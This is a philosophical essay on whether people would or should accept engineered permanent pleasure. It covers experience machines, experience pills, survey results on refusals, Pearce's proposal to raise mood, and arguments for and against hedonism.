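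Young children have few settled values to consult. Howard discusses Gerald Dworkin's view that parents wager that their child will one day see the wisdom of their decision. Parents sometimes lose this wager. Some adults, for example, still resent their childhood piano lessons. If a parent could guarantee the child's later approval by altering the child's brain, the decision would no longer be a wager.

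The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a harder case. A man loves his spouse, Sam, and is devoted to his family, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would replace all these desires with desires for casual sex, sermons, mindless work and television. He would get what he then wanted, with no illusions, and be more satisfied over his whole life. He could still be disappointed by a bad programme, so the test that separated recovery from the surgeon's operation doesn't clearly rule the pill out. Arneson thought that if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake.

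Many people, presumably including Sam, would be sad. Rawls called people who would give up any attachment for greater overall satisfaction "bare persons". If the man would leave Sam for anything slightly more satisfying, he probably does not love Sam in the way he thinks. If he loves Sam more than he loves being satisfied, he should refuse the pill by his present standard, even though his later standard would favour taking it.

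People have reason to consider what they will want later. A woman who spends her pension at thirty wrongs herself at seventy, because she will need the money whatever she now thinks about old age. A defender of the pill may say that a man who refuses it is likewise unfair to his future self. But he will have the new desires, whether for casual sex or sermons, only if he takes the pill, so refusing leaves none of them unsatisfied.

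This distinction bears on Parfit's objection that people who base all reasons on desires can't explain why future reasons should have authority now. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit is partly right, because future reasons only sometimes have present authority. The clearest candidates for such authority are needs that will arise whatever we choose. Desires that a choice would create have a weaker claim, though few people would say that a child's later love of music counts for nothing just because it wouldn't exist without the lessons.

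Replacing a desire isn't always a loss by one's present values either. Someone who loves their partner but keeps wanting a different kind of relationship might gladly take a pill that ended the wanting, because it would protect the attachment they care about more. Arneson's pill is different because it destroys the attachments and keeps only the satisfaction.

Growing up is also more gradual than the surgeon's operation, but this difference matters less than it seems. The reader who mentioned depression argued that people would welcome each of many small improvements until they were one step short of being wireheads, and would then see that the last step was worth taking. Suppose the operation came in 50 steps, each adding 1 point of pleasure and removing 1.6 points of projects. With a weight of 0.5 on pleasure, Ruth would gain 0.5 and lose 0.8 at each step, so she would refuse the first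 one. She would accept the steps only if her weight on pleasure were above about 0.62, the same threshold as before.

The surgeon could get round this by starting with six treatments that feel pleasant, leave her projects intact, and each raise her weight on pleasure by 0.02. She might accept all six. Her weight would then be 0.62, just over the limit, and she would welcome the remaining 50 steps one after another. She would have followed her values at every stage and ended up with a life she would have refused at the start. To avoid this, she would have to look ahead, as the realistic agent does, and turn down the first six treatments because of where they lead.

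Looking ahead to one's later values is harder with real growth, because growth has no fixed destination. Another of Sotala's readers pointed out that the order in which people learn things can affect what they come to value. A student who meets a great music teacher at fifteen and a great medicine teacher at twenty may come to care about different things from one who meets them in the opposite order, and each may be glad of how it turned out. We can call both changes growth, since either student could have found the lessons dull, without deciding which of them ended up with better values.

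## What people say about experience machines, pills and raised mood

Nobody can have the surgeon's operation yet, but philosophers have spent fifty years asking what people would say to similar offers, and since about 2010 some of them have counted the answers. Most of these offers are of enjoyment, so a "yay" here means liking. Most critics of the surgeon rely on the claim that people turn down unlimited pleasure because they value other things more. Counting answers can test that claim, though it can't show whether anyone ought to accept.

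### Smart's electrode operator

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who wrote the first half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), drew on Olds and Milner's experiments with rats. He imagined a bald man of the future with electrodes in his skull, one each for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. To remove practical objections, Smart supposed that the stimulation has no bad after-effects and that the man does his full share of work in an office or factory, then spends a few contented hours at the switch when he gets home. He also supposed that medicine and agriculture have advanced so far that most of humanity could live like this without hunger or disease. Smart thought a pure hedonist would have to call this the society we have been striving for.

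Smart had no doubt that the electrode operator would be contented and enjoying himself, but he was less sure about calling him happy. On Smart's account, people who call someone happy are partly describing that person's contentment and enjoyment, and partly expressing their own approval of that sort of enjoyment, including the prospect of having it themselves. People who want to write a book or get into a cricket team hesitate to call the operator happy because they would not be pleased to hear that they will be electrode operators from tomorrow, even if they know that they will then be perfectly satisfied.

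He had once been in the opposite position. When he bought a cable car ticket, he knew he would regret it once he was hanging over a chasm, but he would have been annoyed if the clerk had refused to sell him one.

Smart concluded that two people could agree on every fact about the operator and still disagree about his life, because their ultimate attitudes differ. In his rough algebra, *x* is how pleasant an experience is, and *y* and *z* are whatever else might make it good. Jeremy Bentham counts only *x*, while Mill multiplies *x* × *y* × *z*. Suppose an evening at the electrodes scores 100, 0.1 and 0.1, and an evening of good conversation scores 10, 1 and 1. Bentham would prefer the electrodes by 100 to 10, and Mill would prefer the conversation by 10 to 1.

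This explains the hesitation over the word "happy", but the surgeon can avoid the word and promise contentment and enjoyment instead. Smart also took the rats' lever-pressing as proof of pleasure, but lever-pressing does not prove pleasure. He can still stipulate that the operator in his thought experiment enjoys himself.

### Nozick's experience machine

The machine in Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974) stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank. Every two years you come out for a few minutes or hours to choose your next two years of experiences. Inside, you think it is all really happening. Other people can use a machine too, so you don't need to stay outside to look after them.

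Nozick expected his readers to refuse, and he gave three reasons:

- People want to do certain things, and not just have the experience of doing them.
- They want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave, kind or witty.
- They want to stay open to contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make.

Nozick then imagined further machines to fill these gaps. A transformation machine would turn you into any sort of person you wanted to be, and a result machine would make whatever difference to the world you would have made. He thought nobody would use the transformation machine to become admirable and then plug into the experience machine. It disturbed him most that all these machines would live our lives for us.

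In a 1989 version of the experience machine, the user enters for life and doesn't remember doing so. Nozick also described a man who is proud of his art and his family. He never learns that the critics only pretend to admire his work, his partner is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few people would wish such a life on their own children, however pleasant it felt. The man's pleasure comes from believing that he is loved, but he wants to actually be loved.

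Nozick also made the stronger claim that contact with reality is important whether or not anyone wants it. Surveys can at most show how many people want such contact and how much pleasure they would give up for it, so they can't establish this claim.

### Why results about the machine may not apply to the surgeon

Nozick's machine gives users false surroundings but doesn't change what they value. A user who valued friendship before entering still values it inside, but mistakenly believes they have friends. The surgeon leaves the patient's picture of the world accurate but makes them react to all of it with delight, so a patient whose friend has died knows it and is pleased.

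Someone who refuses the machine to avoid living in an illusion therefore doesn't have that objection to the surgeon. The patient could write a real novel, but it would probably be bad because every draft would seem equally wonderful to them. But a person who wouldn't mind an illusion might be horrified at the thought of enjoying a friend's death. Smart's operator is an intermediate case, because he knows he is sitting at a switch and he reacts normally for the rest of the day.

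The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a 2021 study by Kelly Inglis at a Chinese university. Inglis asked participants to imagine every sentient being attached to a machine that gives a constant high like that of heroin, with no virtual world. Only 5.3% called this a good future that we should want to achieve. But the question was about a future for everyone rather than a choice for oneself, which may have prompted moral judgements. Some participants may also have pictured the machine as boring or squalid, although it gives nothing but pleasure.

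### Distrust and duty

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven stories about experience machines. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (84%) refused the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the terms of the story, for example that the machine might break down. Another 9% thought it would be depressing to come out every two years. Some students mentioned their responsibilities to other people, which Nozick had asked readers to set aside.

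Weijers counted another 10% as overreacting because they found the machine scary or unnatural. According to the encyclopedia, it is unfair to treat an objection to artificiality as a mistake, because that was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing the machine.

If these groups don't overlap and we leave the disputed 10% in, about 38 of the 66 refusals remain. Eight of these students gave no informative reason, which leaves about 30 who refused for reasons consistent with the story, compared with the 13 who accepted. Distrust and duty therefore explain many of the refusals, but probably not most. This calculation relies on people knowing why they refused, and Weijers warns that some may have made up a reason afterwards.

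Philosophers answer much as the students did. In PhilPapers' 2020 *Survey Results*, 13% of 1,642 philosophers said they would enter the machine or leaned that way, and 77% said they would not. Philosophical training doesn't seem to help people accept the story as given. In Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018), 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misread or resisted the story in some way, compared with 39% of other people. One philosopher, for example, answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son."

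### Attachment to the life one has

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes an experiment in which students filled in a survey and received either a mug or a chocolate bar, chosen at random. About half should have received the one they liked less, but only about 10% took the chance to swap.

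People also tend to weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. Suppose someone values their present life at 50 points and a life in the machine at 80. With losses counted double, they would compare a loss of 100 with a gain of 80 and stay out. If they were already inside, they would compare a loss of 160 with a gain of 50 and stay in.

To find out whether this happens, De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed Nozick's question. Students imagined that a stranger came to their door and explained that, because of a mistake, their whole life so far had been a computer program. They then said whether they wanted to leave the machine. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of the students who learned nothing about their real life wanted to return to it, compared with 13% of those told that they were really in a maximum security prison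 and 50% of those told that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

The 13% comes from students who were choosing between their familiar lives and a prison. Summaries of this study sometimes give only that figure, which makes people seem almost indifferent to reality. The Monaco result is more surprising, since half the students turned down both wealth and reality. Each group had only 24 students, though, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one student.

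The results don't support status quo bias as the whole explanation. If people only wanted to keep what they had, a large majority should have stayed in the machine when they knew nothing about the alternative, but just over half chose to leave everything familiar for a real life that might have been terrible.

Choosing to stay also need not reflect a bias, because a student who leaves the machine loses every friend they have ever had, or at least what they took for friends. In another of De Brigard's versions, real life was nothing like the life the students knew, and 59% chose to stay. The philosopher Basil Smith asked a more varied group of people in two countries a similar question, stressing that they would have to start again, and 71% chose to stay.

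De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks the refusals are poor evidence that people value reality, and adds that people may refuse because they are averse to risk. He also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in experiences they know are simulated. Unlike people in Nozick's tank, though, these users deal with other real people and can log off.

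### How much is reality worth?

Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides. In his last story, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine and nearly all his worst in reality. Boris must now stay permanently in one or the other. About 55% of the students thought the machine would be best for him.

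*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) breaks down the rise from 16% to 55%. Removing irrelevant details from Nozick's story added 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger added 12, and having the stranger's life already split between the machine and reality added another 12. This last change, which targeted the status quo most directly, accounts for less than a third of the rise.

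Löhr mentions people who refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it for good. This difference is hard to interpret. They may think more clearly about a stranger's choice than about their own. Or they may know what they would be giving up, but know nothing about a stranger like Boris except that reality has made him miserable.

People can say Boris should choose the machine without thinking that only pleasure matters. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that they may value both reality and pleasure, and think Boris would gain enough pleasure to outweigh the loss of reality. To test this, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and put it to 81 people online. Of these, 73 said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box by accident or thought the machine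 would be safer or more pleasant.

Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, identifies what he calls the "freebie problem", which makes this result less decisive than it looks. Even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose the real life, because they lose nothing by it and there is a 1% chance that it is better. Rowland didn't offer "the two lives are equally good" as an answer, but only one of the 73 respondents said they would have picked it, and most wrote that reality matters in itself. His survey is therefore good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it can't show how much.

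Part of that weight comes from people's ties to family and friends. In 2018 Weijers offered 140 American adults a permanent place in a machine, where they would meet improved versions of all their favourite people. He told them to assume that it always worked and to ignore the effects on their families, and 42% said accepting would be best for themselves. He then asked another 101 people to also suppose that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68% of them said the same.

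Since Weijers had told both groups to ignore the effects on others, the rise suggests that people had refused partly because they wanted to be with their friends, not only because they felt responsible for them. But some may have been unable to set their duties aside. The remaining 32% would stay out even with nobody they know around them, which is the best evidence in these surveys for an attachment to reality itself. People who had felt more depressed in the past week were more willing to accept the first offer, but Weijers looked at many such traits without correcting for the number of comparisons, so this link may be due to chance.

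### The experience pill

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with something more familiar, an "experience pill" that makes almost all of a person's experiences pleasurable. The person takes it every day for life, with no long-term harm to their health. In their study, 29% of participants accepted a short version of Nozick's machine, but 53% accepted the pill.

Fewer people may distrust a pill than a machine, which would explain some of the difference. But Buscicchi argues that the percentages aren't comparable because the two offers raise separate questions. Someone who takes the pill still sees the world as it is, keeps their real friends and can write a real novel, but gives up feeling the way the situation calls for. The pill therefore offers a choice between pleasure and appropriate feelings, rather than between pleasure and reality as the machine does.

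This makes the pill the closest thing in these surveys to the surgeon's operation, and about half the participants accepted it. That counts against the view that the offer is obviously absurd. However, the description leaves open how much a person on the pill would still care about. Participants could easily have imagined going to work and seeing friends in a wonderful mood, while still preferring some things to others. They might have answered differently if Hindriks and Douven had told them that they would enjoy a funeral as much as a wedding.

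The two researchers also offered a pill that improved people's general functioning instead of manipulating their experiences, and 89% accepted it. So most people don't object to a pill just because it changes them.

### Silverstein's explanation of the refusals

A hedonist can grant that most people want contact with reality and still deny that this counts against hedonism. In *In Defense of Happiness*, Silverstein (2000) argues that pleasure determines which desires people form, including the desire for reality. People who keep track of what is real usually end up happier than those who don't, so people come to want the truth, and they still want it when a machine would make them happier without it. They would refuse the machine even if reality had no value of its own, so their refusal is not evidence that reality has such value.

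The usual reply is that where a desire came from doesn't determine what it is for. A child who takes up the piano for praise can come to care about playing well. Similarly, someone whose wish for real friends grew out of happier times with them may now want the friends themselves.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Silverstein's argument depends on psychological hedonism, and that people who choose the less pleasant option are a counterexample to that theory. But Silverstein may not need such a strong theory. Garson's reinforcement hedonism would be enough, because it holds that people can want reality for its own sake even though that desire comes from past pleasure.

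On that reading, Silverstein gives Ruth no reason to enter the machine by her own standards, since she wants her friends to be real. His argument is about whether the machine would be good for her, and it has some force on that question. If people would value reality whether or not it was valuable, their valuing it is weak evidence that it is valuable. But the same is true of pleasure, since natural selection would presumably have produced creatures that approve of pleasure even if pleasure were worth nothing in itself. A hedonist therefore needs a separate reason to trust people's approval of pleasure while dismissing their approval of reality.

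A weaker version of Silverstein's idea is easier to accept. The thought of climbing into a tank is unpleasant, and people often avoid brief discomfort even when they lose a larger benefit by doing so, as when they put off going to the dentist. Nozick told readers to ignore those few moments of distress, but some readers probably couldn't.

### Pearce's raised scale

The British philosopher David Pearce has argued since the 1990s for using biotechnology to abolish suffering. He proposes raising the whole range of human mood while letting feelings still rise and fall with events, rather than having everyone feel the same bliss all the time. Life at its worst could then feel better than life at its best does now.

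Suppose a friend's visit now feels like +6, a parking fine like −4 and a bereavement like −10. Pearce's change might add 20 to each, making them 26, 16 and 10. The visit would still feel 10 points better than the fine, so the person would have as much reason as before to see friends and park legally. The surgeon would instead set all three at 30.

An obvious worry is that the bereavement now feels as good as the happiest moments of an ordinary life. Pearce can answer that the person still registers the loss, because their mood drops from 26 to 10. Some people will find that sufficient, but others will think grief ought to hurt. Nozick wanted "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to", and he valued being moved by tragedy as well as feeling cheerful. Someone who agrees with him could still welcome a smaller rise, such as 3 points, which would leave the bereavement feeling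 like −7.

In *Wireheading Done Right*, Andrés Gómez-Emilsson is more willing to call what he wants wireheading. He accepts that a person who stimulates a single pleasure is likely to build up a tolerance to it, or to get stuck repeating it and neglect everything else. He considers this a design fault, and thinks a better reward system would keep the person moving between different kinds of happiness, such as excitement, calm contentment and something closer to religious awe, so that they could go on learning and working.

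His design meets many of the practical objections to wireheading, but it is less clear that it meets Nozick's. Rotating through three kinds of bliss gives a person variety, but if the moods change on schedule regardless of what happens to the person's friends, they are no more a response to those friends than a single constant mood would be. For the feelings to be about something, events would have to determine which kind of happiness the person feels next, and how much.

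### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad and that decreasing it would be bad too, they should explain why the present amount is about right. If they can't, they may favor it only because it is the present amount.

Ruth might say that raising everyone's mood by one point would be wrong because people need their low moods. If she also opposes lowering it by one point, as almost everyone would, she has to explain why today's level is best. The claim that evolution has tuned human moods is a weak reason, because evolution favoured whatever helped people to reproduce, not what they would value on reflection. The risks of tampering with the brain are a better reason, but one that would disappear if the treatment turned out to be safe.

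Bostrom and Ord also devised a stricter test, which they illustrated with intelligence. In a version adapted to mood, a chemical in the water is about to make everyone gloomier, so doctors give the whole population a treatment that exactly cancels the effect. Years later the chemical disappears, and people will become happier than they ever were unless they take a drug to prevent it. Someone who thinks they shouldn't take the drug seems to have accepted the higher mood, and can't easily object to reaching it directly. The difficulty of adjusting to a change no longer counts against the higher mood, since people will have to adjust unless they take the drug.

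Weijers treats the reversed machine stories as reversal tests, but the comparison is loose. It makes sense to ask why the present level of mood should be the best, because mood can go up or down by degrees, but reality doesn't vary that way. Someone who would refuse to enter a machine and would also leave one is consistent, and has no current "level" of reality to defend.

### What makes an offer acceptable

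| Offer | Does the person see the world as it is? | Do feelings still depend on events? | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pleasure machine for every sentient being | No | No | 5% |
| Nozick's machine, with an exit every two years | No | On simulated events | 16% |
| Short version of Nozick's machine | No | Hardly | 29% |
| Weijers's permanent machine | No | On simulated events | 42% |
| Experience pill, every day for life | Yes | Hardly | 53% |
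| Pill that improves functioning | Yes | Presumably | 89% |

People accepted the offers that would leave them in the real world most often, and the only one that removed every kind of event least often. This fits the idea that people care about what their feelings are responses to. But the researchers asked different groups different questions, and none of these comparisons changes only one feature. Acceptance rates for two machines that both cut people off from reality differ by 26 percentage points, which shows how much wording and the choice of participants can matter.

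Reversibility has had the least testing. It doesn't make an offer more attractive to everyone, though it would appeal to someone who wanted to try the surgeon's device for a day. Nozick thought that a machine's pleasures might be quite acceptable "in limited doses", but his exits every two years put some of Weijers's students off, and far more people accepted the permanent machine of 2018. An exit is valuable to someone who fears making a mistake, but for someone who expects to enjoy the machine it may only bring regular bad news.

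A useful survey would offer different versions of a pill to similar groups of people. The versions would vary in whether they raised mood slightly or as far as possible, whether a wedding would still feel different from a funeral, and whether people could stop taking them. Far more people would probably accept Pearce's proposal than the surgeon's, as the Tübingen patient's request to be "a little happier" also suggests, but so far that is a guess.

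The reversal test supports Pearce's case more than the surgeon's. Under the test, people who reject even a small rise in mood have to explain why the present level is best. Someone who accepts the small rise but refuses the operation can explain that they would stop at the point where more pleasure would begin to erase the difference between how a friend's visit and a parking fine feel.

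## The hedonist reply that pleasure is good whether or not it is endorsed

A hedonist about value can accept that most people would refuse the surgeon's operation for permanent bliss and still recommend it. People sometimes refuse vaccines that would protect them, and their refusal doesn't make the vaccines useless. If pleasure is good whether or not anyone endorses it, people who refuse the operation are making a similar mistake, and their not endorsing the bliss doesn't justify the refusal.

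Suppose someone is so depressed that they no longer want anything that treatment could help them get. If all reasons come from desires, this person has no reason to accept a treatment that works. Katz, in *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience*, thinks this is a serious objection to such a theory. He says the same about an addict whose craving has left them with no competing desire. In his view, the prospect of feeling better gives both of them a reason to change, whether or not they care about it.

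This is a good argument that people can have reasons they don't endorse. But it doesn't show that all such reasons come from pleasure, since the depressed person may also have reason to be a parent to their children again. The surgeon's operation gives people pleasure and takes away much else, so a hedonist who recommends it also needs an argument that nothing else is good in itself.

### Knowing that pleasure is good by feeling it

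The philosopher Neil Sinhababu has such an argument. A short version appears in Sinhababu's *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, and in slightly simplified form it runs:

1. We should trust a belief to the extent that the process that produced it is reliable.
2. Introspection, or attending to what our experiences are like, is reliable, and it tells us that pleasure is good.
3. No other process is reliable by itself in producing moral beliefs.
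4. So pleasure is probably the only good thing.

He defines the reliability of a process as the share of the beliefs it produces that are true. If someone forms 1,000 beliefs by looking at things and 954 are true, their eyesight is 95.4% reliable.

In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu supports the second premise by comparing pleasure with the look of a lemon. You can tell that your experience of its yellow is bright by attending to the experience, and he thinks you can tell that a pleasure is good in the same way. When he occasionally doubts this, he eats or drinks something pleasant and becomes convinced again. He can't introspect on anyone else's pleasure, but he reasons that an experience exactly like his would be just as good whoever had it, so he thinks everyone's pleasure is good.

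He supports the third premise mainly by pointing to how much people disagree about morality. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women because they were insolent and slept with his mother's suitors, and Homer presents this as part of a happy ending. Cultures have also disagreed about slavery and even genocide. Suppose ten cultures give five incompatible answers to a moral question, with two cultures giving each one. At most two of the ten are right, so if they all reached their answers by the same process, that process was at most 20% reliable on that question.

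Sinhababu's second argument is from evolution. Natural selection favoured moral beliefs that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those beliefs were true. But he thinks that creatures who couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have misjudged their surroundings and died, so selection should have made introspection accurate. Katz adds that pleasure and suffering probably track how well an animal's body is doing, and that young mammals depend on carers who can read their distress. If so, the ability to recognise these feelings is old and useful, and less likely to mislead us than a local moral code.

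Sinhababu says that hedonism will feel wrong even to hedonists, just as an optical illusion looks the same after you learn the truth. So he can accept that most people would refuse experience machines and still think that pleasure is the only thing we know to be good.

Sinhababu doubts that anything other than pleasure is good, but he doesn't deny it, so Ruth's choice depends on how strongly she shares his doubt. Her ordinary life scored 50 for pleasure and 80 for projects, and the altered life scored 100 and 0. Suppose she is certain that pleasure counts and gives a probability *p* to projects counting equally. Her ordinary life is then worth 50 + 80*p* on average, against 100 for the altered one, so she should refuse the alteration only if *p* is above 0.625. If she finds Sinhababu's argument convincing, her *p* will probably be much lower.

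### Feeling good and being good

Carlsmith is willing to grant that we have especially direct knowledge of how our own pleasures feel. He objects to the second premise because it moves from "pleasure feels good" to "pleasure is worth pursuing". A nihilist, who thinks nothing matters, can agree that a hot bath feels wonderful and still deny that anyone has a reason to take one. Brightness is part of what seeing a lemon is like, but it is much less clear that being worth pursuing is part of what a bath feels like.

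Carlsmith presses the objection against two kinds of moral realist. The first kind thinks that goodness is something over and above the natural world. He asks them to imagine that goodness belonged to eating bricks and not to pleasure. Baths would feel exactly as they do now, so introspection would not reveal the difference. A hedonist could reply that introspection also detects goodness, but that is a far bolder claim than saying we know how a bath feels, and people who value friendship could claim an equally mysterious insight into its value.

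Other realists think that goodness is a natural property, and hedonists of this kind will say it is pleasure. They then have to defend a theory of what the word "good" refers to, and they cannot learn whether that theory is right from the bath, however closely they attend to it.

The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette offers a theory of this kind in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*. She asks us to imagine a scientist listing every quality found in human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that the scientist can describe only as "good" and "bad". She argues that we get our idea of intrinsic goodness, the goodness something has in itself, from the first of these, and that "pleasure is intrinsically good" is therefore true by definition.

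Moore would object that we can still sensibly ask whether pleasure is good. Rawlette answers that "good" has several senses, and that we can sensibly ask whether a pleasure is good overall, since it may lead to a hangover. She accepts that a torturer's pleasure is good in itself, but condemns the disposition to enjoy torture because of the suffering it causes. On her view, it would be incoherent to say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way.

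That may be incoherent, but her opponents needn't say it. They can agree that pleasure is good in itself and add that other things are too. To rule this out, she must also claim that "intrinsically good" can refer only to a felt quality. Even if children first learn what goodness is from pleasure, they may later apply the concept correctly to other things, just as a child who learns the word "round" from a ball can correctly apply it to the moon.

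Carlsmith tests Rawlette's view on a physicist called Phoebe, who has signed every form she can find refusing to enter an experience machine. Her neighbour Allan, a hedonist, drugs her and puts her in one anyway, leaving behind an android that her family can't tell from her. Another neighbour, Wendell, sees this and is sure that Allan has wronged her. The hedonist tells Wendell to trust his belief that his hot bath is good but to doubt his belief about Phoebe, because he has direct knowledge of only the bath. Wendell can reply that he has direct knowledge of the bath's pleasantness. To conclude that this pleasantness is good, and that nothing else is, he would have to accept Rawlette's definition of goodness, which he can't confirm by experiencing the bath.

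Rawlette also answers philosophers who think pain is bad only because people object to it. Christine Korsgaard points out that pain is less horrible if you can relax and stop fighting it. Rawlette replies that pain usually combines a bodily sensation with a feeling of badness, and that morphine can remove the second while leaving the first. She also describes how the doctor Paul Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who could no longer feel pain. The sensors warned patients when they were damaging a finger or toe, but the patients carried on. Brand's team then tried a system that caused real pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, and the patients switched it off.

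Rawlette takes this as evidence that the brain needs warnings that really feel bad. That seems plausible, but the patients' response also supports Carlsmith's view. They had good reason to leave the system on, because it protected their hands, but the pain moved them to turn it off. So how strongly a feeling moves someone can be a poor guide to what they have reason to do.

### Should hope resemble what it is about?

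Sinhababu's second argument, in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, tries to connect feeling good with being good without relying on a definition of "good" as pleasure. He starts from the idea that good events are those that everyone, including every possible alien, should be pleased about or hope for. He thinks moral feelings represent the world, as sight does, so people should have accurate ones. He looks for a standard of accuracy that is the same for every possible mind, and settles on resemblance. A portrait is accurate if it looks like the sitter, and empathy is accurate if you feel what the other person feels. Hope is pleasant, so it resembles pleasure. He concludes that everyone should hope for pleasure.

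Unlike Rawlette, he can say that "famine is good" is false without calling it nonsense. But it is hard to see why hope should resemble what people hope for. Fear of a bear can be entirely accurate without resembling one. The dying parent's hope is that a ship will reach harbour, and it seems to come true when the ship arrives, whether or not anyone on board is enjoying themselves.

Sinhababu replies that standards of accuracy other than resemblance would vary from one mind to another. If a feeling were accurate about whatever usually causes it, aliens who delighted in famine would be right to do so. This is an advantage of his theory for readers who already believe in one morality for all possible minds. But someone who thinks differently built minds may have different values can accept the variation and doesn't need the resemblance standard.

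### What introspection can't settle

An anti-realist can object to an assumption behind the third premise. Sinhababu assumes that when two people disagree about a basic moral question, at least one of them is mistaken, and he explicitly sets aside theories that deny this. If values are commitments that people make, two people can make different ones without either being mistaken, just as they can choose different careers. Disagreement would then not be evidence that our moral thinking is unreliable.

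The anti-realist can also argue that introspection may show only that there is nothing wrong with pleasure as such, and that people often come to want it. The surgeon needs a much stronger claim, that more pleasure is always better and that everyone should organise their life accordingly. Suppose two friends agree completely about how a hot bath feels, but one would work for ten years to have such baths for the rest of her life, while the other would rather spend those years with her children. They can differ in this way without either having misjudged the bath. On this view, a person can reasonably choose to live for pleasure, but introspection gives them no grounds for telling everyone else to do the same.

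A hedonist might answer that goodness, like brightness, comes in degrees, so a pleasure twice as intense is twice as good. This helps us compare pleasures with each other, but not with other things. Pain gives the hedonist a better answer. If someone about to suffer pointless agony sincerely says they don't mind, it is hard to believe they aren't making a mistake. Many people who reject hedonism will find this compelling, and it is good evidence that some experiences matter regardless of our commitments, though not that only experiences matter.

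Hedonists sometimes add that nothing would matter in a universe where nobody felt anything. Even if that is right, feeling might be necessary for anything to be valuable without being the only valuable thing, just as fire needs oxygen but also needs fuel. Yudkowsky held a view like this about discovery.

### Is there a feeling that all pleasures share?

Introspection hasn't produced agreement even about what pleasure is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005), Sidgwick looked for a feeling common to all his pleasures and couldn't find one. Fred Feldman, in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert* (1997), says there is no such feeling and that very different feelings can all count as pleasures. The pleasures of a massage, a good joke and relief at an exam result do seem to have little in common.

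This is awkward for Sinhababu, who treats widespread disagreement as a sign that a process is unreliable. He answers that the shared quality is very thin and usually comes mixed with other experiences, as brightness is common to a lemon and a sunny sky. The encyclopedia suggests instead that concentrating on a pleasure may weaken it, making it "easier to notice sideways than straight on". If so, Sidgwick could have missed a feeling that was there, but introspection would also be a less reliable guide to what that feeling is worth. Sinhababu can still appeal to undisputed cases, and he notes that even Eric Schwitzgebel, a leading sceptic about introspection, concedes that people can tell when they are in serious pain.

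Other philosophers say that pleasures have the subject's attitude in common, rather than a feeling. Feldman thinks that pleasure is fundamentally an attitude of being pleased about something, which a person can have without any particular feeling. Heathwood, in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, says that pleasure is the subjective satisfaction of desire, which is roughly wanting something and believing that one has it. He concludes that the best version of hedonism is the same theory as the best version of the view that a good life consists of satisfied desires.

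Parfit described a similar view, preference hedonism, which holds that experiences are pleasures because people want them while having them. He illustrated it with Freud, who refused strong painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. A preference hedonist can say that Freud chose the better state of mind because he preferred it, whereas a hedonist who counts only how pleasant a sensation is would say he chose the worse one.

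On these theories, a feeling is a pleasure only if the person favours it in some way, so the surgeon can't give someone a pleasure they don't favour at all. But a person can favour a feeling without endorsing a life full of it. Someone listening to a malicious story about a colleague likes the feeling while it lasts and wants to hear more, but may also be ashamed of enjoying such stories and would never choose a life full of them. Their attitude to the feeling concerns only the next few minutes, while endorsing a life would also require them to consider everything that life leaves out.

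The surgeon can guarantee that patients will favour each pleasant moment when it comes. But they could still regret the rewiring, just as Parfit's addict regretted the addiction despite wanting every injection.

Smuts (2011), in *The feels good theory of pleasure*, thinks that you want a massage to continue because it feels good, and that theories like Heathwood's get this backwards. Katz also doubts that pleasure is satisfied desire, since an addict's craving can be satisfied without pleasure. Heathwood can reply that the addict has an urge for the drug but isn't really attracted to it. That reply fits the evidence that wanting and liking can occur separately, but being "really attracted" to something then sounds a lot like being "pleased by the thought of it", and pleasure is what the theory was meant to explain.

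A hedonist who accepts an attitude theory can still say that pleasure is good whether or not anyone endorses it on reflection. But they can no longer say that its goodness is independent of every attitude, or compare it to the brightness of a lemon, which doesn't depend on anybody wanting it. Heathwood argues elsewhere that pleasure can give us reasons, and consist partly of desire, even if desires themselves never give us reasons. Similarly, a house can keep out the rain even though none of its bricks could do so alone.

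### When the things we enjoy are good for us

Most hedonists say that a friend's visit is good for you because of the pleasure it causes. *Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies 2025) defends the view that the visit itself is good for you because you take pleasure in it. Pallies thinks the visit and the pleasure are both good for you, so he is not a hedonist. To take pleasure in something, you must have a pleasant experience that represents it. If a solar flare cheered you up through some strange chain of causes, but your experience didn't represent the flare, you would not be taking pleasure in it.

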